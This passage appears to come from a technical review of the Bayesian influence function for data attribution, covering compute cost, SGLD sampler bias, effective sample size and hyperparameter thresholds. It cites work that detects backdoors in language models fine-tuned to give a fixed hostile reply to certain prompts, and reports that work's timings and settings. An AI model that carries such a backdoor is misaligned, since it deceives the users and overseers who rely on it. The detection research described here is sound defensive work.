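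The BIF has a clearer advantage for scoring single tokens. A forward pass already gives the loss on every token, so scores for all pairs of training and query tokens need no extra passes, though the traces grow with the length of the text, to about 125 million numbers in this benchmark. EK-FAC can split a score among the training tokens with little extra compute, but to split it among the query tokens as well, it has to treat each of them as a separate query. For questions about individual tokens in a few hundred texts, the BIF may well need less compute than EK-FAC.

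### Timings on a single GPU

Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who used loss traces to detect backdoors, report how long their runs took on one H100 GPU. They tested image classifiers and two language models, Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they had fine-tuned to give a fixed hostile reply to certain prompts. Each run's example count includes the trusted examples.

| Network | Examples | Draws | Total time | Time per example per draw |
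|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12,000 images | 2,000 | 25 min | 0.06 ms |
| Gemma 2-2B | 939 texts | 1,000 | 3 h 10 min | 12 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 939 texts | 1,000 | 6 h 45 min | 26 ms |

Per example and draw, Gemma took roughly 190 times as long as the image classifier, and Llama roughly 410 times as long. A language model has far more weights and has to apply nearly all of them to every token. Llama has about three times as many weights as Gemma but took only about twice as long, so time does not always rise in proportion to size.

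These runs confirm that measuring losses takes most of the compute. The language-model sampler used batches of eight texts, so a gradient step took about as much compute as 24 forward passes, compared with 939 for measuring the losses.

At Llama's speed, 1,000 draws over a million texts of similar length would take one H100 about 300 days, which is a large but possible job for a cluster. But a training set for a model of this size contains hundreds of millions of texts.

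### Scoring a whole training set

Training computes a gradient for each example, which takes as much compute as three forward passes. A draw needs one forward pass per example. If the model saw each example once in training, scoring the full training set takes a third of a training run's compute per draw, so N draws take as much compute as N/3 training runs. For the 2,000 draws of the Pythia benchmark, that is about 670 training runs. If the model went through its data twice, training took twice as much compute, so the same draws would equal about 335 training runs.

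For comparison, Kreer and colleagues retrained 100 models to measure the LDS. If each model trains on half of the data, this takes as much compute as 50 full training runs. Sampling-based scores for a whole training set would therefore take more compute than the retraining experiment that could test them, even though the scores are meant to make retraining unnecessary.

In the slides for their ICLR 2026 talk, Kreer and colleagues list 50 million tokens of data and a model size of about 3 billion parameters as limits of scale. The slides don't say how many draws this assumes. With 2,000 draws, 50 million tokens would require forward passes over 100 billion tokens, which takes as much compute as training the model on 33 billion tokens. EK-FAC probably starts to need less compute well before the data reaches that size. Training sets are also much larger than 50 million tokens. The English part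 of C4, a widely used collection of web text, has 160 billion, about 3,200 times as many.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The most direct way to save compute is to take fewer draws, since compute falls in proportion to their number. Kreer and colleagues report interpretable results from 100 to 1,000 draws, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues needed only about 250 to detect backdoored images. How many draws a reliable ranking needs is a statistical question, but even a very small number would take too much compute for a whole training set. At 250 draws, the method uses as much compute as about 83 training runs. Even a single draw, which contains no information about covariance, uses a third of a training run.

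Preselecting candidates saves much more. A faster method can search the full training set and select, say, the 10,000 most promising texts. At Llama's speed, 1,000 draws over those would take about 72 hours on one H100. But the BIF can then only reorder the texts that the faster method has found. The BIF is supposed to pick up effects that gradients miss, and a filter based on gradients may discard exactly the texts where those effects matter. Adding some randomly chosen texts to the candidates would give an idea of how much the filter misses.

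For questions about kinds of text rather than individual texts, a sample of each kind may be enough. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) study which parts of the Dolma3 corpus contribute to a model's social reasoning. They sort the corpus into bins, average the influence scores within each bin and test selected bins by making the model unlearn them. Their data page, *Capabilibara*, lists average scores for 576 bins. They use a gradient method, but the same design would suit the BIF. Twenty texts from each bin would total 11,520 texts and take about 83 hours of sampling at Llama's speed. The averages would be useful only if influence varied less within the bins than between them.

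Computing the covariance online saves memory but not time. The program keeps running averages of the losses and running sums of their products, updating them after each draw instead of storing the traces. Kreer and colleagues put the memory at O((n + q)²), which is less than the traces need only when there are more draws than examples. That count includes pairs of training examples, which attribution doesn't need. If the program keeps only the pairs of a training example and a query, it stores about nq numbers, which saves memory whenever there are fewer queries than draws. Without the traces, nobody can check afterwards whether the chains had settled or process the losses differently.

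If the program stores the sampled weights and the training traces, a new query needs only N forward passes, one at each stored set of weights. Kreer and colleagues list poor reuse across queries as a weakness of the BIF, but a new query needs a new run only if the program discards the sampled weights. For an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, 2,000 sets take up 32 terabytes, and the traces for C4's 365 million texts would add about 3 terabytes. A large laboratory could store this much, but producing it would still take hundreds of training runs' worth of forward passes.

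### Gradient indexes

Gradient-index methods make this kind of reuse practical. They compute the gradient of every training example once, compress it and store it. For a new query, they compute and compress one more gradient and compare it with the stored ones. Building the index takes about as much arithmetic as one pass of training, whereas the BIF would need N/3 passes.

Compressing the gradients makes it possible to store them. The full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of 365 million texts would require almost six exabytes. A random projection replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of numbers, each a random combination of the original entries. Inner products between the short lists approximate those between the full gradients.

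TrackStar, the method of *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), does this for all of English C4, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. It applies an approximate curvature correction and compares each query with every training example, without first filtering the texts by shared words. According to Kreer and colleagues, the index takes up to 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per text, which puts TrackStar in "a distinct resource class" from methods that work on subsets of the data. That is fair as far as storage goes, but the BIF would need far more compute to cover the same data.

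LoGra, from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), makes the compression itself cheaper by using the structure of the gradient. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gradient for a text is a sum over tokens:

gradient = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ

Here aₜ is the layer's input at token t and gₜ is the gradient at its output. LoGra projects the two vectors separately, so it never builds the full gradient matrix. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, its gradient has almost 17 million entries. Projecting both vectors to length 64 reduces this to 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries.

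The same work also found that outliers with very large gradients often rank first by plain influence score, so it divides each score by a measure of the training example's influence on itself. The normalised BIF corrects for a similar problem.

Compression discards information, which the BIF avoids by working directly with the losses. Its traces are also compact, storing 2,000 numbers per example in 8 kilobytes, compared with TrackStar's 240 kilobytes. But they take a lot of compute to produce, because each number requires a separate forward pass, whereas a single gradient supplies all the numbers in a TrackStar index entry.

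### What the 2026 libraries can do

Software for gradient methods has improved quickly since the Pythia benchmark. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) is a library that can either store an index on disk or stream the training examples and keep only their scores. Streaming needs little storage and no compression, but the user has to choose the queries in advance. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson handled models of up to 72 billion parameters for plain gradient comparison and up to 14 billion for EK-FAC.

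Liu and colleagues released dattri-LLM in September 2026. On four H200 GPUs, it ran a compressed form of EK-FAC on Qwen models of up to 110 billion parameters. It processed 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second at 110 billion parameters and 116 per second at 3 billion, where Kronfluence processed one per second. Most of this difference comes from compression. Kronfluence decomposes the full matrices, which takes a fixed amount of time and so makes up a large share of the total in a test with only 512 training sequences. dattri-LLM decomposes matrices of 64 by 64. With full matrices on Pythia-410M, dattri-LLM was only about 1.6 times as fast as Kronfluence.

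The BIF's hundredfold lead on Pythia is therefore over only one configuration of EK-FAC, and a compressed version of EK-FAC might remove much of it. At 7 billion parameters, dattri-LLM needs about 0.05 GPU-seconds per sequence, while the BIF needs 26 on Llama with 1,000 draws. The hardware and the texts differ, but the ratio of about 500 is close to what we would expect from the number of passes, since 1,000 forward passes take 333 times as much compute as one gradient.

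Liu and colleagues also compared the methods' speed and accuracy. They trained each model on 512 sequences of 128 tokens, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. For each method, the table gives the rank correlation between its scores and the resulting changes in loss, averaged over 64 queries, and the time to score all the queries on one B200 GPU.

| Method | GPT-2: correlation | GPT-2: time | OLMo-3-7B: correlation | OLMo-3-7B: time |
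|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, reduced | 0.76 | 28 s | 0.63 | 170 s |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 | 15 s | 0.30 | 126 s |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.66 | 17 s | 0.40 | 3,444 s |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 34 s | 0.37 | 368 s |
| MAGIC | 0.83 | 1,265 s | out of memory | out of memory |

Compression did not reduce EK-FAC's accuracy on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it made EK-FAC 27 times faster but lowered the correlation by a quarter. The most accurate methods in the table track the training process. MAGIC differentiates through the entire training run, and AdamW-influence estimates how an example's effect passes through the later steps of the optimiser. The reduced version of AdamW-influence in the table does this for only some of the weights in each layer.

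Quirke and colleagues found an even larger gap when they fine-tuned GPT-2 and retrained it on 400 subsets. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They advise using the method that comes closest to differentiating through the full training process, within the limits of one's resources.

That advice often can't apply to finished models, because methods that follow training need checkpoints saved during training, and the developers of many open models release only the final weights. The BIF needs only those weights and suitable text for the gradient steps, so the alternatives to it for such models are EK-FAC and the gradient indexes. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Quirke and colleagues included the BIF in their benchmarks. At Llama's speed, 1,000 draws over the 576 sequences of the OLMo test would take about four hours on one H100, so a direct comparison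 on a model of that size would be practical.

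## How many independent samples do the chains yield, and how many does a ranking need?

The compute for a sampling-based estimate grows in proportion to the number of draws, so it is useful to know how few are enough. Two kinds of error limit the estimate's accuracy. Sampling variance comes from having a finite number of draws, and it shrinks as the chains run longer. Sampler bias is a systematic difference between the distribution of the sampled weights and the localised posterior, and some of it remains however long the chains run. Each SGLD step moves the weights only a little, so successive draws repeat much of the same information, and a thousand of them can carry as little information as a dozen independent draws.

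### Sampler bias

A fixed step size makes the weights spread out slightly too far. We can work out the effect for a quadratic bowl. Let k be the total strength of the pull towards the centre, which is the curvature of the total loss times β, plus γ. One step multiplies the displacement by 1 − εk/2 and adds noise of variance ε, so the variance settles at

variance = 1 / (k(1 − εk/4))

instead of the correct 1/k. In the two-example network with β = 1, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, k is 5. The variance comes out as 0.229 instead of 0.2, which changes the BIF from 0.72 to 0.81. When εk reaches 4, the variance is infinite and the chain diverges, so the steepest direction in the network limits the step size for all the others.

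Minibatches also add noise. If each batch in the same network holds only one of the two examples, the estimated slope of the total loss is always 4 too high or 4 too low. That raises the noise variance per step from 0.10 to 0.14, the variance of the weight to 0.32 and the BIF to 1.08, which is 1.5 times the correct value. The variance of this extra noise is proportional to ε² and falls as the batch size grows, while the variance of the noise that SGLD adds by design is proportional to ε. Smaller steps or larger batches therefore reduce this error.

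Whether minibatches still save compute depends on the accuracy required. Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, compared SGLD with the same process run on full gradients. When batches are much smaller than the dataset, SGLD needs less compute unless the dataset has fewer examples than roughly the reciprocal of the target error, which is about a hundred for an error of 0.01. Larger batches add little compute for the BIF. In the Pythia speed benchmark, doubling the batch size would halve the variance of the minibatch noise and require about 19% more forward passes.

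A third source of bias is recording from a chain before it has settled. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran SGLD on each attention head and feed-forward block of Pythia-1B at 154 training checkpoints. Each chain took 100 initial steps and then 60 more, and the estimates average the loss over all 160. In 90.5% of 20,654 cases, the mean loss was still higher over the last 30 steps than over the 30 before them. They therefore treat the results as the response to a perturbation of limited length rather than as posterior averages.

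### Why the convergence theorems may not apply

Proofs that SGLD converges generally assume that the gradient of the log-posterior grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, argue that this assumption is probably incompatible with degenerate loss landscapes, those with a singular Hessian at the minimum. They prove that it fails for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices. With two or more layers, the loss is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers, so its gradient grows faster than linearly. They also cite a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler and colleagues that the full-gradient version of the sampler diverges under such growth.

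The loss w⁴ is an example. Without the noise and the localising pull, an SGLD step takes w to w(1 − 2εw²). With ε = 0.01, any weight beyond 10 overshoots zero and lands further out on the other side, so 11 goes to −15.6 and then to 61. The noise will eventually carry the chain beyond 10, so the chain has no long-run distribution. However, a weight of 10 is e^10,000 times less likely than a weight of 0 under the target distribution, so no real run would ever get there. The theorem therefore describes a failure that may never happen in practice, but the positive theorems don't cover this case either. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling as an unexplained empirical fact and call for guarantees that cover only the neighbourhood of the trained weights.

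### A benchmark with known answers

Without a theorem, one can test a sampler on a quantity whose true value is known. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the local learning coefficient, λ. The volume of weights whose loss is within a small amount a of the minimum is roughly proportional to a^λ, so λ measures how fast that volume shrinks as a decreases. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, a direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction in which it doesn't change adds nothing. One estimates λ by averaging the rise in mean loss over the draws and multiplying by nβ.

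Nobody can compute λ exactly for most networks, but a formula gives it for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated deep linear networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million weights, and placed each at one of its most degenerate optimal points. They could also test less degenerate points in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. They discarded the first 90% of each 50,000-step run.

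The comparison covered five samplers: plain SGLD, two variants that adapt the step size to each weight (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that add momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but the adaptive ones were accurate over a wider range and had a better combination of average error and scatter. At the step sizes where plain SGLD came close to the right average, many of its runs diverged. The adaptive samplers also ranked networks by λ more reliably. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 weights and narrower at 100 million than at 10 million.

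The results were more mixed for the small networks. The momentum samplers did best overall. Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate points but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated λ at the less degenerate points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

The benchmark supports using adaptive samplers, but it is a limited test for influence scores. λ depends on the average of the total loss, to which flat directions contribute almost nothing, so a chain that had hardly moved along them could still give an accurate estimate of λ. The BIF gives flat directions the most weight, so its estimate from the same chain would be wrong for any pair of examples whose losses vary along them. The benchmark's chains were also much longer than those used for influence, which run for 100 to 1,000 draws. Its largest networks had 100 million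 weights, while the language models of interest have billions.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a more direct check on a toy problem. It first sets a range of sampler settings by matching λ on a deep linear network, and again finds that RMSPropSGLD works better than plain SGLD. It then compares the BIF on such networks with the effect of leaving out single examples, at successive points in training and for many combinations of settings.

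### RMSprop preconditioning

Preconditioning means rescaling the steps separately for each weight. RMSprop does this with a running average v of each weight's squared gradient g:

v ← b·v + (1 − b)·g²

step size for this weight = ε / (√v + a)

Here b is a number just below 1 that sets how much weight the average gives to older values, and a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with larger gradients take shorter steps. The same step size applies to both the pull and the noise, so the target distribution would stay the same if v were constant. Because v changes during sampling, an exact method would need an extra correction term, which Hitchcock and Hoogland leave out.

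Suppose the pull on one weight (the steep one) is 100 times as strong as the pull on another (the flat one). With a plain step of ε = 1/k, which is safe for the steep weight, the flat weight needs about 200 steps to lose most of its correlation with its starting position. For losses that are minus log-probabilities, squared gradients are roughly proportional to curvature, so √v is about 10 times as large for the steep weight. Scaling each weight's step by 1/√v therefore makes the flat weight's steps ten times as long, and it needs only about 20. This works for individual weights, but a flat direction that combines many weights may gain much less.

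Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried both samplers on a small language model with four attention layers. The loss traces from RMSPropSGLD had fewer spikes, and when its step size was too large, it returned invalid numbers, which made the failure obvious. Plain SGLD could instead return a plausible but wrong estimate. Obvious failures are useful for influence scores on large models, where the true answer is always unknown.

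### How long a chain remembers its past

For plain SGLD, we can calculate how quickly a chain forgets its position in a flat direction. The loss gradient there is zero, so only the localising pull and the noise act on the displacement u from the trained weights:

u′ = (1 − εγ/2)·u + ξ

After t steps, a fraction (1 − εγ/2)ᵗ ≈ exp(−εγt/2) of the original displacement is left. The relaxation time, after which this fraction has fallen to 1/e, or 37%, is therefore

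relaxation time ≈ 2/(εγ) steps

Positive curvature speeds up relaxation. In a direction where the mean loss has curvature h, γ + nβh replaces γ, so flat directions relax most slowly as long as no curvature is negative. The relaxation times below are calculated from Kreer and colleagues' published settings, not measured.

| Experiment | ε | γ | Relaxation time | Chains × draws | Burn-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
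| CIFAR-10 retraining test | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 20 steps | 4 × 100 | 0 |
| Inception-v1 comparison | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 20 steps | 15 × 1,000 | 10 |
| Pythia-14M retraining test | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 50,000 | 20 steps | 4 × 300 | 150 |
| Pythia-2.8B token illustrations | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7,000 | 357 steps | 5 × 1,000 | 100 |
| Pythia speed benchmark | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 1,333 steps | 4 × 500 | 0 |

In the speed benchmark, the chains stopped well before one relaxation time had passed. The variance in a flat direction approaches its final value as 1 − exp(−εγt), so it had reached only 53% of that value by the last step and averaged 30% over the run. The benchmark measured time, not accuracy, but running the chains until they settled would have taken longer. A burn-in of 4,000 steps, or three relaxation times, would multiply the number of forward passes by about 2.5, even though the program doesn't measure the example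 losses during burn-in.

The same formula helps explain why the losses were still rising in Ji and colleagues' Pythia-1B runs. For a single attention head, they used ε = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and γ = 0.012, which gives a relaxation time of 6.7 million steps, but each chain ran for only 160 steps.

Preconditioning can change all these numbers because it gives each weight its own step size. With a = 0.1, for example, a weight with very small gradients takes steps ten times as long as ε, which would cut 1,333 steps to 133. Kreer and colleagues report better results with RMSprop, but their list of settings doesn't show which runs used it. The calculated times therefore don't prove that any particular run failed, but they are a reason to measure the real times.

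Chains that relax quickly can still give poor scores. The Pythia-14M chains have a calculated relaxation time of 20 steps and a burn-in more than seven times as long. Yet even after a wide search over settings, the BIF reached an LDS of only 0.11 on that model, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC.

### From correlated draws to independent ones

The autocorrelation ρ(t) is the correlation between a loss trace and the same trace t draws later. It determines how many independent draws would estimate the trace's mean equally well:

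effective sample size = N / (1 + 2Σₜ ρ(t))

If ρ(t) decays as exp(−t/T), where T is the relaxation time, the denominator is about 2T. *Training-Free Generation of Protein Sequences from Small Family Alignments via Stochastic Attention* (2026) reports that 3,000 successive draws from a Langevin sampler were equivalent to only 32 to 42 independent ones. That sampler ran on a much simpler landscape than a neural network's loss.

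An influence score depends on how two traces vary together, so the number of independent samples is calculated slightly differently. When the traces are unrelated, the error in their correlation depends on the product of their autocorrelations, which decays twice as fast as either one alone. N draws are then equivalent to about N/T independent ones.

By this calculation, the 5,000 draws behind the Pythia-2.8B illustrations are equivalent to about 14 independent draws in flat directions. The CIFAR-10 run yields about 20, the Pythia-14M run 60 and the Inception-v1 run 750. The formula is not meaningful for the speed benchmark because its chains had not settled. These are worst cases, since losses that vary mainly along curved directions decorrelate sooner.

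Twenty independent draws seem too few for the BIF to have matched EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, but curvature and preconditioning may have made the actual number higher. A good LDS is also easier to achieve than an accurate ranking of single images, because it only requires putting 100 large groups of images in the right order, which is possible even when most individual scores are poor.

Shrinking the step size and taking proportionally more draws reduces the bias from the step size but leaves the effective sample size about the same. *Patterning* (2026) did this for its experiments on language models, cutting the step size to about a third and roughly tripling the number of draws, which it describes as sampling the same process at a finer time resolution. In a second experiment, on matching parentheses, larger steps made the sampler unstable, so the paper used ε = 3 × 10⁻⁶ with γ = 500 and took four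 chains of 5,000 draws. Under plain SGLD, those 20,000 draws would be equivalent to about 15 independent draws in flat directions.

### How many draws a ranking needs

With N independent draws, the standard error of an estimated correlation r is approximately

standard error ≈ (1 − r²)/√(N − 1)

Suppose two training examples have true correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 with a query. We need about 2,700 independent draws for the gap between them to be twice its standard error, if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Fewer may be enough when the two examples' losses move closely together, because the errors in the estimates then partly cancel. Even so, ordering similar examples correctly takes many more draws than separating strongly related examples from unrelated ones.

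The number of candidates also matters, because a search returns the training example with the highest score, and among enough unrelated examples some will match the query's trace by luck. The next table gives the typical largest absolute correlation when every true correlation is zero, calculated for independent candidates with normally distributed losses.

| Independent draws | Standard error near zero | Largest of 400 candidates | Largest of 50 million candidates |
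|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Kreer and colleagues give 50 million tokens as the limit of the method's scale. Among that many tokens, one with a true correlation of 0.3 would stand out clearly with 2,000 independent draws. With 50 draws, the top-ranked tokens would mostly be chance matches with estimated correlations near 0.7. A user who saw only the scores might mistake these for strong relationships.

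The number of independent draws a ranking needs depends far more on the strength of the true correlations than on the number of candidates. Going from 400 candidates to 50 million only about triples the number of draws, while halving the true correlation quadruples it. With 50 million candidate tokens, a true correlation of 0.3 needs about 400 independent draws to exceed the highest chance correlation, and one of 0.1 needs more than 3,000. Real losses can require more draws, because a few large spikes that coincide by chance in two traces can produce a high correlation.

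### The rank limit

The number of draws also limits how much structure the full table of scores can contain. Subtracting the mean from a trace of N draws leaves a point in a space of N − 1 dimensions. The covariance matrix consists of inner products between such points, so its rank is at most N − 1, however many tokens it covers. With two draws, every loss either rises or falls from one to the other, so every correlation is +1 or −1.

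*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) estimated susceptibilities, a close relative of the BIF, for 780,000 tokens in context. If a BIF matrix for that many tokens were computed from 2,000 draws, each token would be a vector in 1,999 dimensions, and all of the roughly 300 billion pairwise correlations would come from these vectors. That many vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the root-mean-square correlation between different tokens would be at least 0.022, even if no two tokens were truly related. This minimum is essentially the standard error for 2,000 independent draws, so no later processing of the same traces can remove the noise from the whole matrix at once.

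The limit does little harm if a few hundred patterns account for most of the true covariance, as they might if the losses depend on a modest number of shared skills. It matters more when inverting the matrix to find a change in the data that would produce a desired change in the model. Elliott and Murfet show that a sampling error δ in the matrix causes an error of about δ/σ² in the inverse, where σ is the strength of the pattern. If δ is 0.01, the inverse for a pattern of strength 0.1 is 10 with an error of about 1, while for a pattern of strength 0.01 it is 100 with an error of about 100. They recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), where λ is a small positive constant, to keep weak patterns from dominating the result.

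### Spacing out the draws

Running several SGLD steps between draws can make the draws more independent without much extra compute. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) ran 30 steps between draws on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the answers of other language models. It took 100 draws from each of four chains.

In the backdoor tests of Lyons Keenan and colleagues on language models, one SGLD step took as much compute as 24 forward passes, and measuring the losses took as much as 939. Taking thirty steps per draw instead of one would raise the compute per draw from 963 to 1,659 passes. If the relaxation time were 30 steps, each draw would then be worth about three quarters of an independent one instead of a thirtieth, so the same number of draws would give more than twenty times the effective sample size for 1.7 times the compute.

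*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) advises against heavy thinning (keeping only every k-th draw) in favor of reporting the effective sample size. This makes sense for the learning coefficient, because each step already yields a loss and discarding it saves no computation. The BIF requires a separate pass over every example for each draw, so it is better to space the draws about one relaxation time apart.

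### Checking a run

The usual first check is to plot the loss against the step number. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if these traces have large spikes, fail to level off or show significant autocorrelation, or if separate chains level off at different values. It runs 16 chains of 200 draws for one of its models and computes the standard error from the differences between chains, which requires no estimate of the autocorrelation. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* warns that a chain with too small a step can freeze near its starting point yet still produce a trace that looks stable.

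The Gelman–Rubin statistic, R̂, is a common numerical check that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and it is close to 1 when the chains agree. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) accepts sampler settings with an R̂ of up to 1.10 over four chains, while Ji and colleagues, in a second experiment with a more exact sampler, require an R̂ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. For settled chains, R̂² − 1 is roughly one divided by the effective sample size of a single chain, so 1.10 corresponds to about 5 independent draws per chain and 1.01 to about 50. Five draws per chain may be enough to estimate an average loss, but with only 20 draws from four such chains, chance correlations could reach 0.65 among just 400 candidates.

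R̂ can also miss a trend that all the chains share. If the loss rises by the same amount in every chain, the chain means agree and R̂ stays near 1. Splitting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains reveals the trend.

The total loss can settle before the losses on individual examples do, so these checks should also cover a sample of individual traces. Ji and colleagues' second experiment sampled one component of Pythia-1B at a time, using full gradients and a test that rejects bad steps. Of 630 pairs of runs, 405 passed the checks on the loss, but only 329 passed for every quantity recorded. Most of the failures occurred either at the lowest temperatures, where the steepest directions forced small steps and the rest of the weights moved slowly, or in large feed-forward blocks that had too much room to move.

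The most relevant check for influence scores is whether two halves of the chains produce the same ranking, especially among the top ten or hundred. The split has to be between chains, because neighbouring draws from one chain are nearly identical. If scores from the two halves correlate at 0.5, scores from two complete runs, each with the full number of chains, would correlate at about 0.67. The chains need different minibatches as well as different noise. In their SGLD runs, Ji and colleagues gave both chains the same order of batches, which can make chains agree more than independent ones would.

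Comparing traces from different chains shows how large correlations can get by chance. If we pair a query's trace from one chain with the training traces from another, the two come from different weights, so they should be unrelated. Any high correlation between them is due to luck or to a drift that all traces share. Real scores, which pair traces from the same chain, should clearly exceed these correlations.

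A ranking can repeat perfectly and still be biased, because all the chains share the same step size and starting point. To test for bias from the step size, one can halve it, double the number of steps between draws and run the chains again. If the ranking then changes by more than it did between the two halves of the original run, the step was too large.

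## What do the temperature, the localisation and the choice of weights change?

The BIF is a covariance over a distribution of weights, and three choices define that distribution: the effective inverse temperature nβ, the localisation strength γ and the set of weights that the sampler may move. Even an unbiased sampler with unlimited draws would give different influence scores if these choices changed. The step size and the number of draws only affect how accurately a run estimates the covariance. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous understanding of how to choose nβ and γ.

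### Which directions count

Let H̄ be the Hessian of the mean training loss, which is the Hessian of the total loss divided by n. The leading term of the BIF is then

BIF ≈ −∇φᵀ(nβH̄ + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

This is easier to follow one direction at a time. Take a direction in which the mean loss has curvature h, the observable has slope a and the training example's loss has slope b. It contributes

−ab / (nβh + γ)

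The two terms in the denominator are equal when h = γ/(nβ). When h is well above this value, the curvature determines how far the sampler moves, and the contribution is close to the classical −ab/(nβh). When h is well below it, the pull towards the trained weights determines how far the sampler moves, so every such direction has the same weight, 1/γ.

Suppose that nβ is 10 and that the two losses vary along only two directions. In the steep direction, h is 10 and the losses slope the same way, with ab = 4. In the flat direction, h is 0.1 and they slope opposite ways, with ab = −1. If γ is 10, the contributions are −4/110 and +1/11, which add up to +0.055, so extra weight on the training example raises the query's loss. If γ is 1,000, they are −4/1,100 and +1/1,001, which add up to −0.003, so extra weight lowers it. The sign changes when γ is 32, which puts the threshold at 3.2. Neither result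 contains sampling error, so the change of sign comes from γ alone.

If the two losses vary only along directions far below the threshold, the leading term becomes −∇φᵀ∇ℓᵢ/γ. This is GradSim multiplied by a negative constant, and the normalised BIF becomes minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A run of 1,000 draws then uses over 300 times the compute of one gradient per example to estimate a quantity that can be calculated exactly from those gradients.

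To leading order, the ranking depends only on the ratio γ/(nβ), which acts as the damping constant. Multiplying both γ and nβ by ten keeps this ratio the same, but it shrinks the cloud of sampled weights by a factor of about three in every direction and makes the second-order trace term ten times smaller relative to the leading term. A tight cloud therefore reproduces the damped classical formula. The extra information that Kreer and colleagues count as an advantage of the BIF appears only when the cloud is wide. A wide cloud, however, may include networks that no longer behave like the trained one.

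Setting nβ equal to n gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, but the published runs use much smaller values. On CIFAR-10, nβ was 200 although n was 47,500, so the loss constrained the weights only as strongly as 200 images would. Kreer and colleagues argue that the amount of data training effectively uses is not obviously n, so they tune nβ instead of fixing it at n.

### How close are the published runs to GradSim?

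| Run | nβ | γ | Threshold γ/(nβ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B token illustrations | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Pythia speed benchmark | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 retraining test | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Pythia-14M retraining test | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |
| Inception-v1 comparison | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Gemma 2-2B backdoor test | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

Kreer and colleagues don't report the curvatures of their models, so we can only judge these thresholds indirectly. In most networks, a few directions are steep and the rest are nearly flat. Lyons Keenan and colleagues computed the full Hessian of a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights and found that 127 directions held 90% of the total curvature. Most directions will therefore be below almost any threshold, but they matter less than their number suggests because gradients are concentrated too. For ordinary images, 208 directions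 held 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. The BIF differs from GradSim if the few hundred steep directions are above the threshold.

On CIFAR-10, at least some of them probably were, because the BIF consistently beat GradSim at a threshold of 50, which it could not have done if the two had been the same up to scale. The backdoor results are less clear. In a sweep on a CIFAR-10 classifier, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found strong detection whenever γ was above 1,000, at values of nβ from 10 to 10,000. Those settings cover thresholds from 0.3 to 10,000. If detection works equally well at both ends of that range, curvature may contribute little to it, and the cosine between two gradients might work just as well. They don't report that comparison, which would be especially useful for Gemma because its threshold is by far the highest in the table.

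Ji and colleagues measured curvature in all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of the language model Pythia-1B. Their figures aren't directly comparable with the thresholds above, because they used a bracket-matching task and measured each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights. For weights of about 0.02, for example, converting to ordinary units multiplies the curvature by 2,500. When they sampled with standard localisation, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions "leaves only the prior", meaning the loss no longer shapes the distribution, and a BIF computed at that setting would be GradSim.

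The curvature also has a simple upper limit, which is the average squared length of the gradient when the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. For a model that outputs probabilities, the Gauss–Newton curvatures add up to this average, so no single curvature can be larger. If the average for Gemma were far below 5,000, every direction would be in the GradSim regime.

The thresholds also depend on how a program scales the loss. Kreer and colleagues define the loss on a text as the sum over its tokens, whereas Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the mean. Summing instead of averaging multiplies every curvature by the number of tokens. The Pythia-14M test used texts of 1,024 tokens, so if its sampler used the sum, its threshold of 62.5 corresponds to 0.06 for a mean loss.

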